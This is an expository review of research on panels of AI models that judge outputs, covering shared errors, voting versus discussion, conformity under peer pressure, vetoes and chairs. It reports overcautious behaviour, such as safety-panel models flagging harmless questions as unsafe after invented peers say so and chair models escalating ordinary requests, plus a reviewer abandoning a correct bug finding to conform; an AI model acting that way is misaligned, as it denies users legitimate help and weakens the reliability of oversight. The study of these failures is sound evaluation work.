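Reviewers that share errors will sometimes all agree on a wrong verdict, and the votes then give no warning. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured how often this happens in medicine. They used a system that samples eight answers to a question and stops if all eight match. Otherwise, it looks up medical texts and tries again.

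| Test | Questions with eight matching answers at the start | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA, expert level | 29% | 79.0% |

All eight answers came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, so these figures show the danger of repeated sampling, not how often a mixed panel fails. A model trained for medicine, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, was wrong on 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers. Mixed panels have the same problem to a lesser degree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and all the Claude models it tested got the same six of 46 questions wrong on a hard science test, often with high confidence, though that sample is tiny.

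Agreement among models is still informative. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the MNLI items where it was unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest. A developer can therefore use split votes to decide which outputs need a closer look, but a unanimous vote is not near-certain to be right. The panel was wrong on 9.1% of its unanimous items, compared with about 0.02% for nine independent reviewers with the same accuracy.

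Wang and colleagues tested unanimous answers by having the system search for evidence against its own answer and then answer again. Between 14.0% and 26.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The changes depended on the evidence, since an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA. But right answers are much more common, so most changes can still be for the worse. In one version of the test, 12.0% of the 100 wrong MedQA answers changed and 3.6% of the 646 right ones did, which is about 12 corrections and 23 new errors. It is therefore better to use a change to flag an answer for human review than to reverse the verdict automatically.

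### The defence of panels

Defenders of panels accept most of these measurements but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. They point out that the sceptics compare a panel with its best member, which a developer can't identify without labels, as in Verga and colleagues' experiment. Someone who picks a reviewer at random should expect average performance. Kohli's nine models were right on 67.5% of the MNLI items on average, while their majority vote was right on 72.0%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes the same argument and recommends three or four models from different families. It concedes that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

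The best reviewer changes from task to task. In Kohli's tests, it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Yang and colleagues found a different best reviewer on each of three sets of paired answers. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini was the most accurate of their four reviewers on most sets of items, but Luna was the most accurate on one set and Jev on another. They chose the best reviewer using the same items they scored it on, which gives that reviewer an unfair advantage over the panel.

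Sceptics can answer that a few hundred labels would remove much of this uncertainty. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes settled after about 200 to 300 items, and the same labels would show which reviewers are clearly better than others. The defence is therefore strongest when labels are unavailable, or when the outputs under review keep changing and old labels no longer apply. Even then, a majority may not beat its average member. On the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, GPT, Claude and Grok averaged 71% accuracy, while their majority vote was right on 68.0%, though the scoring counted ties as errors.

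A panel can also outperform its members when its effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for products in online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which left only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual reviewer. The correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families, so family mattered more here than in Kohli's tests. Badshah and Sajjad's panel is another exception to the sceptics' rule, as it beat every individual reviewer at checking factual answers against a reference.

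These differences suggest that correlation depends on the task. Acharya and colleagues found average correlations of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, where GPT-4 had written the reference labels. These correlations are between scores rather than errors, so they overstate the problem, because good reviewers should give similar scores to the same output. The result also depends on what the panel is estimating. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same three datasets that Kohli used. The panel was worth about two votes when they counted right and wrong labels, but its departures from the full spread of human opinion were as varied as those of four to six people.

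In the same study, researchers started with panels of the five and seven most accurate models, then replaced at most two members whose errors overlapped with the rest. The replacements ranked 15th or lower in accuracy, yet the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The gain is small, and a developer needs labelled outputs to find such swaps, but the result shows that the most accurate individual models don't always make the most accurate panel.

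### A test that would settle the matter

The evidence so far favours the sceptics on independence. In most of these studies, a panel of any size was worth between one and four independent reviewers. Whether a panel is worth buying is less clear, because few of the comparisons gave the single reviewer the same handicap as the panel. A fair test would go like this:

1. Collect outputs of the kind that the panel will review, with a ground truth that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as test results or planted errors.
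2. Use half of them to choose the best single reviewer, the members of the panel and its voting rule.
3. Give both sides the same budget, so that the single reviewer can spend the difference on longer checks or on running the code.
4. Compare them on the other half, and on outputs from an author model that neither side has reviewed before, with pass marks that make both reject the same share of sound work.

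If the panel approved fewer bad outputs on several different tasks, the sceptics would be wrong about its value even if they are right about shared errors. If the single reviewer did as well as the panel, including on the new author model's outputs, the argument that nobody knows the best reviewer in advance would be much weaker. The test would need about 2,000 bad outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points in false approval rates at the usual 5% significance level, if the panel and the single reviewer disagreed on 10% of bad outputs.

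## Does discussion correct errors or spread them?

When most of a panel shares a mistake, voting can't fix it, but discussion might if one reviewer has seen the problem and can convince the rest. A reviewer can also convince the rest of something false, and critics of discussion think this happens about as often. They also argue that when a panel discusses and then votes, most of the benefit comes from the vote.

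The outcome depends on who changes sides. Suppose a share *a* of the reviewers' verdicts are right before discussion. A wrong reviewer switches to the right verdict with probability *w*, and a right one switches to the wrong verdict with probability *b*. Discussion raises the reviewers' average accuracy only if

$$(1-a)\,w > a\,b$$

If 70% of verdicts are right before discussion, discussion raises accuracy only if wrong reviewers are more than 2.3 times as likely to switch as right ones. If 90% are right, wrong reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to switch. Good reviewers therefore gain little from discussion unless it changes a much larger share of wrong verdicts than of right ones.

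### A model in which discussion changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, put the critics' case into mathematics. In their model, a reviewer's belief is a list of positive numbers α, one for each possible verdict. They work like votes that the reviewer has already counted. To reach a verdict, the reviewer draws a set of probabilities θ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1, and then draws the verdict *y* from θ:

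$$\theta_{i,t} \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha_{i,t}), \qquad y_{i,t} \sim \mathrm{Categorical}(\theta_{i,t})$$

On average, the chance of each verdict is its share of the total. After every round, the reviewer counts the verdicts it has seen, including its own, and adds the counts *c* to its list:

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t-1} + c_{i,t}$$

Let *p* be the chance that the reviewer is right, *A* the total of its list and *n* the number of verdicts it sees. If the reviewers that cast those verdicts are on average as likely to be right as it is, it should expect *np* right verdicts. Its expected belief in the next round is then

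$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = \frac{A\,p_{t-1} + n\,p_{t-1}}{A + n} = p_{t-1}$$

Some discussions move the reviewers towards the truth and others move them away, and the two effects cancel out. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale.

Take five copies of one reviewer judging a bad output. Each starts with 7 for rejecting and 3 for approving, so it rejects with probability 0.7, as in the running example. All five see all five verdicts:

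| Reviewers that reject | Chance | New list | New chance of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8% | 12 and 3 | 80.0% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 11 and 4 | 73.3% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 10 and 5 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 13.2% | 9 and 6 | 60.0% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 8 and 7 | 53.3% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 7 and 8 | 46.7% |

Weighted by the chances in the second column, the last column averages exactly 70%.

The theorem is about the average reviewer, and the panel does slightly worse after discussion. Before discussion, the majority rejects the bad output 83.7% of the time. This falls to 82.6% after one round because all five reviewers now hold the same belief, so an unlucky first round affects them all. Further rounds would lower it to about 80%.

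The result holds for copies of one model that all read one another, but it can fail if each copy reads only its neighbours or if the panel is mixed. Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and another 50%. If both lists total 10, one exchange moves the reviewers to 86.7% and 53.3%, and their average stays at 70%. If the better reviewer's list totals 30, that reviewer drops only to 88.8% and the average rises to 71.0%. If the worse reviewer has the longer list instead, the average falls to 69.0%. So discussion can raise average accuracy even among reviewers that merely count votes, if the better ones shift less.

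### Voting and discussion on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues then compared the two methods with five copies of a small model. The seven benchmarks ranged from arithmetic to medicine, and they tried nine versions of discussion:

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best version of discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

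Qwen's result comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and the version of discussion that did best overall was right 76% of the time. On the other six benchmarks, that version averaged 73.4% and voting averaged 73.2%. With Llama, voting still leads discussion by 2.3 points when arithmetic is excluded.

Only one of the seven benchmarks involves reviewing, with models picking the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Discussion often did better than voting on this task. Llama's vote was right 49.7% of the time, compared with 52.3–54.0% after discussion in which copies of the model read one another's output directly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so none of these panels was much use as a reviewer.

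The individual copies' accuracy mostly stayed flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. The clearest exception was Qwen on formal logic, whose accuracy fell from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 5. In another test, the researchers made each copy keep its answer once it was right. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds of discussion from 70.8% to 82.9%, six points above the vote. The method requires knowing the answers in advance, but it shows how much accuracy discussion loses when reviewers abandon correct answers.

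Some of the earlier enthusiasm for discussion may also be explained by how programs read the models' answers. When Choi and colleagues used an older program to read answers to school maths problems, discussion beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. Voting won by 94.0% to 88.7% when they asked for answers in a fixed format that a program could read reliably.

### Comparing the two theorems

Hu and colleagues prove that discussion beats majority voting, which seems to contradict this theorem. The conclusions differ because the two theorems rest on different assumptions about how reviewers use each other's messages.

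| | Theorem for discussion | Martingale theorem | Does it hold for AI reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a message conveys | How well each reading of the task explains it | One vote | Each holds in part |
| Who is on the panel | Models that do best under the true reading of the task | Models as likely to be right as those they read | The second holds for copies, but rarely for a mixed panel |
| Independence | Responses are independent once the reading is fixed | Verdicts are independent once beliefs are fixed | Doubtful, because reviewers share errors |
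| Starting point | At least one response favours the true reading | No such requirement | The first fails if every reviewer misses the flaw |

The martingale theorem doesn't account for the reasons reviewers give. If one reviewer finds a damning entry in an error log, the counting model treats that reviewer's vote to reject like any other vote. Hu and colleagues' model does allow one good response to outweigh several bad ones, but it doesn't establish that this usually happens. Whether reviewers respond more to the reasons they read or to the number of votes on each side is therefore an empirical question.

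### Direct tests on reviewers

*SLMJury* tested discussion among small models that checked answers to maths, science and general questions. Three models gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided.

| Panel | After discussion | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 86.92% | 87.61% |
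| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.04% | 87.81% |
| Best mix of different models | 84.52% | 87.81% |

The losses of 0.69, 0.77 and 3.29 points are too large to be chance, since each is based on 64,824 verdicts. The best voting panel in the same study gained 0.06 points over the best reviewer, but that panel had different and stronger members, so the study doesn't compare voting and discussion among the same reviewers.

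The researchers suspect that a right-or-wrong verdict gives reviewers too little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread. The reviewers could also all see the correct answer, and none had evidence that the others lacked, which is when discussion helps least.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared panels whose members judge separately with the role-playing discussions of *ChatEval*. The researchers measured consistency instead of accuracy. Each reviewer compared the same two answers twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers counted how often the two verdicts conflicted, since at least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong. The test included easy pairs, with answers from models of very different ability, and hard pairs, with both answers from a single model.

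| Reviewer | Conflicts, easy pairs | Conflicts, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best member of a strong panel | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Strong panel, voting separately | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best member of a weaker panel | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Weaker panel, voting separately | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B alone | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after discussion | 33.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B alone | 18.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-30B after discussion | 26.1% | 51.8% |

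Panels whose members judged separately were slightly more consistent than their best members, while discussion made reviewers less consistent in three of four cases. The exception is doubtful because Qwen3-30B alone gave conflicting verdicts on 41.3% of the hard pairs in the paper's main test, which is better than the 51.8% after discussion. Using fewer rounds, different roles or simultaneous messages didn't remove the harm.

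The comparison is uneven because the separate panels mixed three models, while each discussion used one model in three roles. The roles may have contributed to the discussions' worse results. A reviewer can also be consistently wrong, although models with more conflicts made more errors on a benchmark with known answers.

### How one round removes disagreement

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) studied discussion among seven reviewers from different providers as they judged programs. The reviewers first voted independently. In each of three further rounds, every reviewer saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of the reasoning behind each. The ground truth came from running the programs on a full set of tests.

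| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Reviewers that changed their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 39.5% | – |
| 1 | 95.2% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.1% |

The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two programs out of 291. In a slightly larger sample, 96.3% of the verdicts that reviewers changed in the first round moved towards the majority they saw. One reviewer correctly found a bug but dropped its objection because most of the others had approved the program.

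After three rounds of discussion, the panel was wrong about nearly as many programs as before, but its mistakes were harder to spot. Before discussion, it was wrong on 24 programs, and the vote was split on 16 of them. Afterwards, it was wrong on 22 and unanimous on all 22. Sending split votes to a person for checking would have caught two-thirds of the errors before discussion and none afterwards.

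Discussion also removed the chance to correct the panel with outside evidence. Shu replaced each reviewer's vote in turn with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Before discussion, this corrected the panel's verdict in 8 of 2,037 cases. After one or more rounds of discussion, it never changed a verdict, because replacing one of seven votes can reverse the majority only if the vote is 4–3. A developer that has tests should therefore run them before the reviewers talk.

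It would be natural to blame conformity for all of this, but Shu ran controls that point to another cause. The reviewers judged the same 280 programs again under different conditions:

| What the reviewers saw the second time | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First vote, for comparison) | 43.2% |
| Nothing new, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
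| The others' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Asking reviewers to look again, without any contact between them, produced about 80% of the increase in agreement. Showing them each other's real verdicts added six points, and including reasons added only another 4.3. Other reviewers' votes mainly affected which way a reviewer moved. Even when the verdicts shown were random, 89.5% of changes went towards the apparent majority. So these reviewers behaved more as if they were counting votes, as in the martingale theorem, than weighing arguments.

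The experiment provides the least evidence about closely split panels, where discussion should matter most. Shu dropped a program whenever any reviewer's response was unreadable, which removed 277 of the 600 programs by the first round. Of those, 31.1% had split the panel 4–3, compared with 3.7% of the programs that remained. The length limits may also have cut off arguments that would have changed reviewers' minds for good reasons. In a smaller test on maths problems, however, one round of discussion again raised unanimity, from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

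### Conformity in safety panels

Conformity means changing a verdict because others disagree, without a new reason. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) isolated conformity by using invented peers. Six open models judged whether items from six safety datasets were harmful, then judged the same items again after reading six lines of text attributed to these peers. In one version, all six peers gave the wrong verdict with no reason. In the control, all six abstained.

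The error of interest is the false alarm, where a reviewer flags a harmless item as unsafe. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six reviewers did.

| Condition | False alarms, average reviewer | False alarms, panel |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| After six peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| After six peers answer "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

Voting reduces the reviewers' errors in the first two rows but increases them in the last. Four of the six models almost always changed their verdict to "unsafe" when the peers pushed for it, and four votes are enough for a majority. Of the other two, OLMo-2-7B already flagged nearly every harmless item when the peers abstained, and only Qwen2.5-32B mostly kept its own verdicts. One of the harmless items was a question about the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when judging alone and unsafe after reading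 the peers' verdicts.

Peers mostly failed to push reviewers towards "safe". Reviewers that disagreed with their peers switched 75.3% of the time when the peers said "unsafe", but only 16.8% of the time when the peers said "safe". False peers raised the average reviewer's rate of missed harmful items from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's rate rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%, because only one model switched to "safe" in most cases and the others outvoted it. Voting thus protects a panel from a misleading message that sways a minority of reviewers, but amplifies the effect of one that sways a majority.

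After reviewers had judged items safe, even one wrong peer raised the share they then flagged by about 12 points, and six wrong peers raised it to 96%. Doubt about the items doesn't explain this, because reviewers still switched 85.7% of the time when they had given a harmless item the lowest possible severity score.

These results probably overstate the danger for a current panel. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and most were from 2024. Real reviewers also rarely face six peers that are all wrong and give no reasons. False alarms rose by 20 points even when the peers abstained, which suggests that these models easily changed their answers when asked any second question. But a developer can't assume that a newer model will be more resistant, because in a small test of OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini switched its answer on 8–20% of harmless items, depending on the dataset,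 while the newer GPT-5.4 mini switched on 12–58%.

Asking a model to think independently does not reliably undo the influence of other verdicts in its prompt. When Hu and Qu tried this on the Qwen model with the most cases to study, it restored 44% of the verdicts that had shifted. Leaving the other verdicts out of the prompt avoids the problem.

### Discussion outside reviewing

Kaushal and Singh (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, reported an even worse result for discussion. Five small models answered 270 questions, and GPT-4o chose the best answer either directly or after models had argued for the different answers. The direct choice won 82.5% of the time and the debate 13.8%. But GPT-4o also judged which method's answer was better, so it was partly grading its own earlier choice, which makes the result weak evidence against discussion.

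Two other studies looked at what happens during a discussion. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three copies of a model diagnose diseases, each reading one other copy's answer. If the copies had only averaged their opinions, none could have become more confident than the most confident copy was at the start. Yet confidence in the right diagnosis sometimes exceeded that level. They attribute this to a hidden anchor, a belief of the model's own that keeps influencing its answers regardless of the answer it reads.

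For Llama 3.1 70B, the anchor explained 44% of the variation in how opinions moved in new discussions, compared with about 5% for averaging. For Qwen3-32B, the anchor did no better than averaging, and for gpt-oss-20b it did much worse. Rising confidence doesn't contradict the martingale theorem, which only rules out a rise on average. In the example above, belief rises from 70% to 80% when all five reviewers vote correctly.

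In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups of models lose facts as they discuss moral or political questions. They gave each model some of the facts and an initial opinion, then tracked which important facts still appeared in any model's messages. After three rounds on news topics, groups of GPT-4.1 still mentioned only 27–32% of the important facts, compared with 62–65% for Gemini 3 and 70–72% for Qwen 3.5. Meanwhile, the models' opinions grew more alike.

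Some of this loss may only reflect shorter messages, because a fact can shape an opinion even if the group later stops repeating it. In a review panel, a flaw reported in the first round could be missing from the messages that reviewers read in the third. A program can prevent this by including the full first reviews in every round.

### When discussion is likely to help

Discussion is most likely to correct errors when one reviewer has evidence that the others lack, as in the earlier forecasting experiment. The others must also be able to check that evidence, which is possible with a line number, a failing test or a log entry but not with a general impression of quality.

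For discussion to correct errors, the reviewers that are right must also be harder to sway than those that are wrong. In the study of code reviewers, the share of verdicts that a model changed after reading the others' opinions ranged from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6. The models ranked almost the same when the opinions were random, so a developer can measure how easily a model is swayed simply by showing it made-up verdicts. A reviewer that is accurate but easily swayed should vote before it reads the others' opinions.

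Showing reviewers the reasons without the vote count probably also helps, though none of the experiments above tested this. A reported bug still reveals which way its finder voted, but not how many others disagreed.

The harm depends on which way reviewers conform. If they accept each other's warnings more readily than each other's reassurances, discussion leads to more blocking, as a lower threshold would. That may suit a panel whose rejections get a second check, but not a filter that blocks messages automatically.

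### An experiment that would decide

The existing studies can't settle whether reasons correct errors, because they vary too many things at once or leave out the contested cases. A better experiment would use current models from different developers and programs with planted bugs. All the reviewers would vote separately first, and then judge each program again under one of five conditions:

| What a reviewer sees the second time | What the condition measures |
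|---|---|
| Only its own first review | The effect of looking again |
| The others' verdicts | Conformity |
| The others' reasons, without verdicts or a vote count | The effect of evidence |
| The others' verdicts and reasons | Ordinary discussion |
| Equally long arguments for the wrong verdict | How easily false reasons persuade |

The programs should include many where only one or two reviewers found the bug. If a response is unreadable, the experimenter should repeat the question rather than drop the program. Every condition should have the same budget. The main comparison is between the majority's accuracy after seeing the other reviewers' reasons and its accuracy after only looking again.

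If discussion corrects errors through the reasons reviewers share, sharing reasons should improve accuracy more than a second look does, mainly on programs where a minority had found the bug, and true reasons should persuade far more reviewers than false ones. If discussion mostly spreads the majority's view, sharing verdicts without reasons should have nearly the same effect as sharing reasons, and minorities that found a real bug should usually give in.

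## When one reviewer has a veto or the final say

A developer who trusts one reviewer more than the rest can give it more power than a single vote. A veto lets that reviewer block an approval but not force one, while making it the chair lets it decide either way. A developer can also keep majority voting but allow a program or another model to side with the minority when the vote is split.

Software sometimes gives one model the final say by default. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a framework in which models discuss a task and then vote. If they have no decision after the last round, the program uses the first model's solution.

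### A veto in the five-reviewer example

Suppose reviewer A holds a veto, and the panel approves an output only if a majority that includes A approves it. A must then approve, along with at least two of the other four. If each reviewer approves 90% of sound outputs and 30% of bad ones, and they err independently, the panel's approval rates are

$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{sound}) = 0.9 \times \left[1 - 0.1^4 - 4(0.9)(0.1)^3\right] = 0.9 \times 0.9963 = 0.897$$

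$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{bad}) = 0.3 \times \left[1 - 0.7^4 - 4(0.3)(0.7)^3\right] = 0.3 \times 0.3483 = 0.104$$

Compared with plain majority rule, the veto cuts false approvals from 16.3% to 10.4% but raises false rejections from 0.9% to 10.3%. Requiring four approvals from any of the reviewers is better than the veto on both counts, with 3.1% false approvals and 8.1% false rejections. A veto is therefore a poor choice if its holder is no better than the other reviewers.

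The veto holder's error rates limit what the panel can achieve. A rejects 10% of sound outputs and the other reviewers can't overturn those rejections, so the panel can't pass more than 90% of sound work, however many reviewers join. But A's veto also prevents the panel from passing more than 30% of bad outputs, and the other reviewers can catch some of the bad outputs that A approves.

The veto looks much better if A is a strong reviewer. Suppose A runs the code while the others only read it, and so approves 99% of sound outputs and 2% of bad ones:

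| Rule | Sound passed, A like the others | Bad passed, A like the others | Sound passed, A stronger | Bad passed, A stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.1% | 16.3% | 99.6% | 8.9% |
| Majority that includes A | 89.7% | 10.4% | 98.6% | 0.7% |
| Any four approvals | 91.9% | 3.1% | 94.5% | 1.0% |
| A alone | 90.0% | 30.0% | 99.0% | 2.0% |

With the stronger A, the veto produces fewer errors of both kinds than the four-approval rule. It also lets through about a third as many bad outputs as A would alone. But a developer needs labelled outputs to know which of these cases applies.

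### Counting decisive votes

The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s, measures how much power a voting rule gives each member. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) uses it to study countries' power at the International Monetary Fund. A member's vote is decisive if changing it would change the outcome. The index is the member's share of all decisive votes:

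$$\beta_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

where *d*ᵢ is the number of combinations of the other members' votes in which member *i* is decisive.

In the panel of five, the four reviewers other than A can vote in 16 ways. A is decisive when at least two of them approve, which happens in 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 combinations. B is decisive only if A and exactly one of C, D and E approve, which gives 3 combinations. C, D and E are each decisive in 3 combinations too, so there are 11 + 4 × 3 = 23 decisive votes. A has 11 of them, or 48% of the power, and each of the others has 3, or 13%. Under plain majority rule, each reviewer would have 20%.

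The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which isn't realistic for reviewers that are usually right. On a sound output, at least two of the other four almost always approve, so A's vote is decisive 99.6% of the time and B's only 2.4%. On a bad output, A's vote is decisive 34.8% of the time and B's 13.2%. The 48% therefore understates A's control over whether sound work is approved, which is nearly complete.

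### Why a veto can beat unanimity

Some groups can't function unless every member can block a decision. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, argue that even these groups should not require unanimous consent. They propose a ballot with three options: consent, dissent and veto. The group adopts a reform if a majority consents and nobody vetoes. Unanimity gives members only two options, so anyone who withholds consent blocks the reform.

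In their example, three members judge a reform that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time, and the two mistakes are equally serious. The group does best by adopting the reform if at least two signals are favourable, which gives the right decision 74.1% of the time. With the three-option ballot, members achieve this by consenting after a favourable signal and dissenting after an unfavourable one.

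Under unanimity, a member with an unfavourable signal knows that its veto matters only if the other two consent, which suggests that their signals were favourable. It is therefore tempted to vote strategically, meaning that it consents against its own evidence. If it does so with probability σ, the benefit of vetoing a bad reform equals the cost of vetoing a good one when

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\sigma\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\sigma\right)^2$$

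This gives σ ≈ 0.32, and the group is then right 65.0% of the time, about 88% as often as with the three-option ballot. If members voted honestly under unanimity, always following their signals, the group would be right less often, 63.0% of the time.

Bouton and colleagues prove more generally that their ballot does at least as well as unanimity, under these assumptions:

- Members' signals are independent once it is settled whether the reform is good.
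- Members either share the goal of adopting only good reforms or privately oppose any change.
- They can't exchange information quickly and honestly before the vote.
- They settle on the better of the ballot's two equilibria, since the other one reproduces the results of unanimity.

The main proof also assumes that members with the shared goal are equally cautious, though the result held in every case of a numerical test with three members and two levels of caution.

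An AI panel may not satisfy the first assumption, because its reviewers share errors. It also rarely needs to give every reviewer a veto. The United Nations Security Council is a closer parallel to a panel that gives a veto to particular reviewers, because only its five permanent members, out of 15, hold one. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution can abstain, and the resolution still passes with nine votes in favour. Between 1946 and 1997, the Council adopted 300 of its 1,068 resolutions without all five permanent members voting in favour.

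A review panel could use the same middle option. Suppose A keeps its original error rates and finds conclusive evidence against 40% of bad outputs and no sound ones. If A vetoes only those outputs and casts an ordinary vote on the rest, the panel passes 13.0% of bad outputs, compared with 16.3% under majority rule, and the same 99.1% of sound ones. The assumption that A never finds "conclusive" evidence against a sound output is optimistic, but a developer can test it.

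### Few tests of a formal veto

Very few experiments give one named AI reviewer a formal veto over a panel. The closest example is *Cherry-pick Override*, where three models checked claims against evidence. A separate checker split each claim into parts and looked for evidence on both sides of each part. If it found conflicting evidence on a part that mattered, it could block a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" and change it to "conflicting".

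| Rule | Took a side on 150 conflicting claims | Right on 100 one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 28 | 78 |
| Majority, with a veto for the checker | 15 | 65 |
| Any one reviewer can flag a conflict | 15 | 67 |

The named veto did no better than letting any of the three reviewers flag a conflict. This may be because the checker was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also on the panel. When the checker judged the claims alone, it was right on only 39 of the one-sided claims, so it would have done much worse as the sole judge than as a veto-holder.

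The sample also makes the veto look better than it is, because more than half of the sample's claims are conflicting. In the development set of the underlying benchmark, only 38 of 500 claims are conflicting. At the same error rates, the veto would prevent about three unwarranted verdicts there and lose more than 50 correct ones.

*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) sets out a rule that lets any one verifier block a change to a wireless network. Its experiments used simulated votes, so they don't show how often a real model would block a sound change.

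### How chairs weigh the opinions they read

Because a chair can side with a single reviewer, it may favour some kinds of opinion over others without anyone having chosen that rule.

*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested this with eight models and 2,400 requests based on incident reports from fields such as aviation and emergency management. The right response to each request was to cooperate, refuse, or escalate to a higher authority. Three specialists looked for policy violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight. They made their recommendations separately, had one chance to revise them if they disagreed, and then passed them to a chair. The models judged requests rather than another model's work, but the chair's task was the same as on a review panel.

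When one specialist disagreed with the other two, the chairs had very different habits:

| Chair | Lone recommendation | How often the chair followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | Escalate | 69.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Escalate | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Escalate | 44.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Refuse | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Cooperate | 80.5% |

Mistral treated one call for escalation almost as a veto, but followed a lone recommendation to cooperate only 0.2% of the time. Replacing it with Llama would reverse the panel's leaning, even with the same instructions. The models also responded differently depending on the specialist's role. Mistral responded most to calls for escalation from the oversight specialist, and Gemini Flash to those from the specialist in hidden harm.

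On average, models answering alone escalated 3.8% of the requests they should have handled directly. That rose to 28.3% when a chair combined the specialists' advice, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 55.5%. The specialists contributed to this as well as the chairs, because every specialist's job was to look for reasons not to cooperate. Removing the oversight specialist cut Phi-4's unnecessary escalations from 41.9% to 22.7%.

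When the specialists disagreed, all eight chairs were more accurate than a majority vote of the same specialists, four of them by less than five points. Some of that lead may come from three-way splits, which have no majority. These results are therefore better evidence that chairs are unpredictable than that they are worse than voting.

The way an argument is presented can also sway a chair. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied a representative agent that hears its peers' views and decides for the group. The agent's accuracy fell when more peers argued against the right answer, when the peers were more capable, and when their arguments were longer. In a vote, a long argument counts no more than a short one. A developer who uses a chair can partly restore that equality by limiting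 the length of each review and hiding which model wrote it.

Adding a chair may also bring little benefit. In *AstroReview* (2025), which assesses proposals for telescope time, a panel of several reviewers and a chair recognised good proposals only slightly more often than one reviewer did. The chair's summary often departed from the individual reviews. The strongest set-up, which also checked the reviews' reliability, recognised only 46% of the weak proposals. However, these were artificial drafts that kept some of the appeal of good ones.

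### When to overturn a majority

An overturning rule interferes less than a chair does, because it doesn't affect unanimous verdicts or most split votes. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the rule helps only if more than half of the verdicts it changes were wrong.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao et al., 2026) tested such rules on 1,754 questions that GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered and then discussed for two rounds. The models split 2–1 in the final vote on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those. A rule that sided with the minority on exactly those 175 questions would have raised overall accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

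The researchers trained a small statistical classifier to estimate the chance that the minority was right. It used 22 features of the discussion, such as how often participants endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the minority kept its position. The classifier overturned the majority only if its estimate was above a threshold. The researchers compared the classifier with GPT-4o, which read the whole discussion and chose a side.

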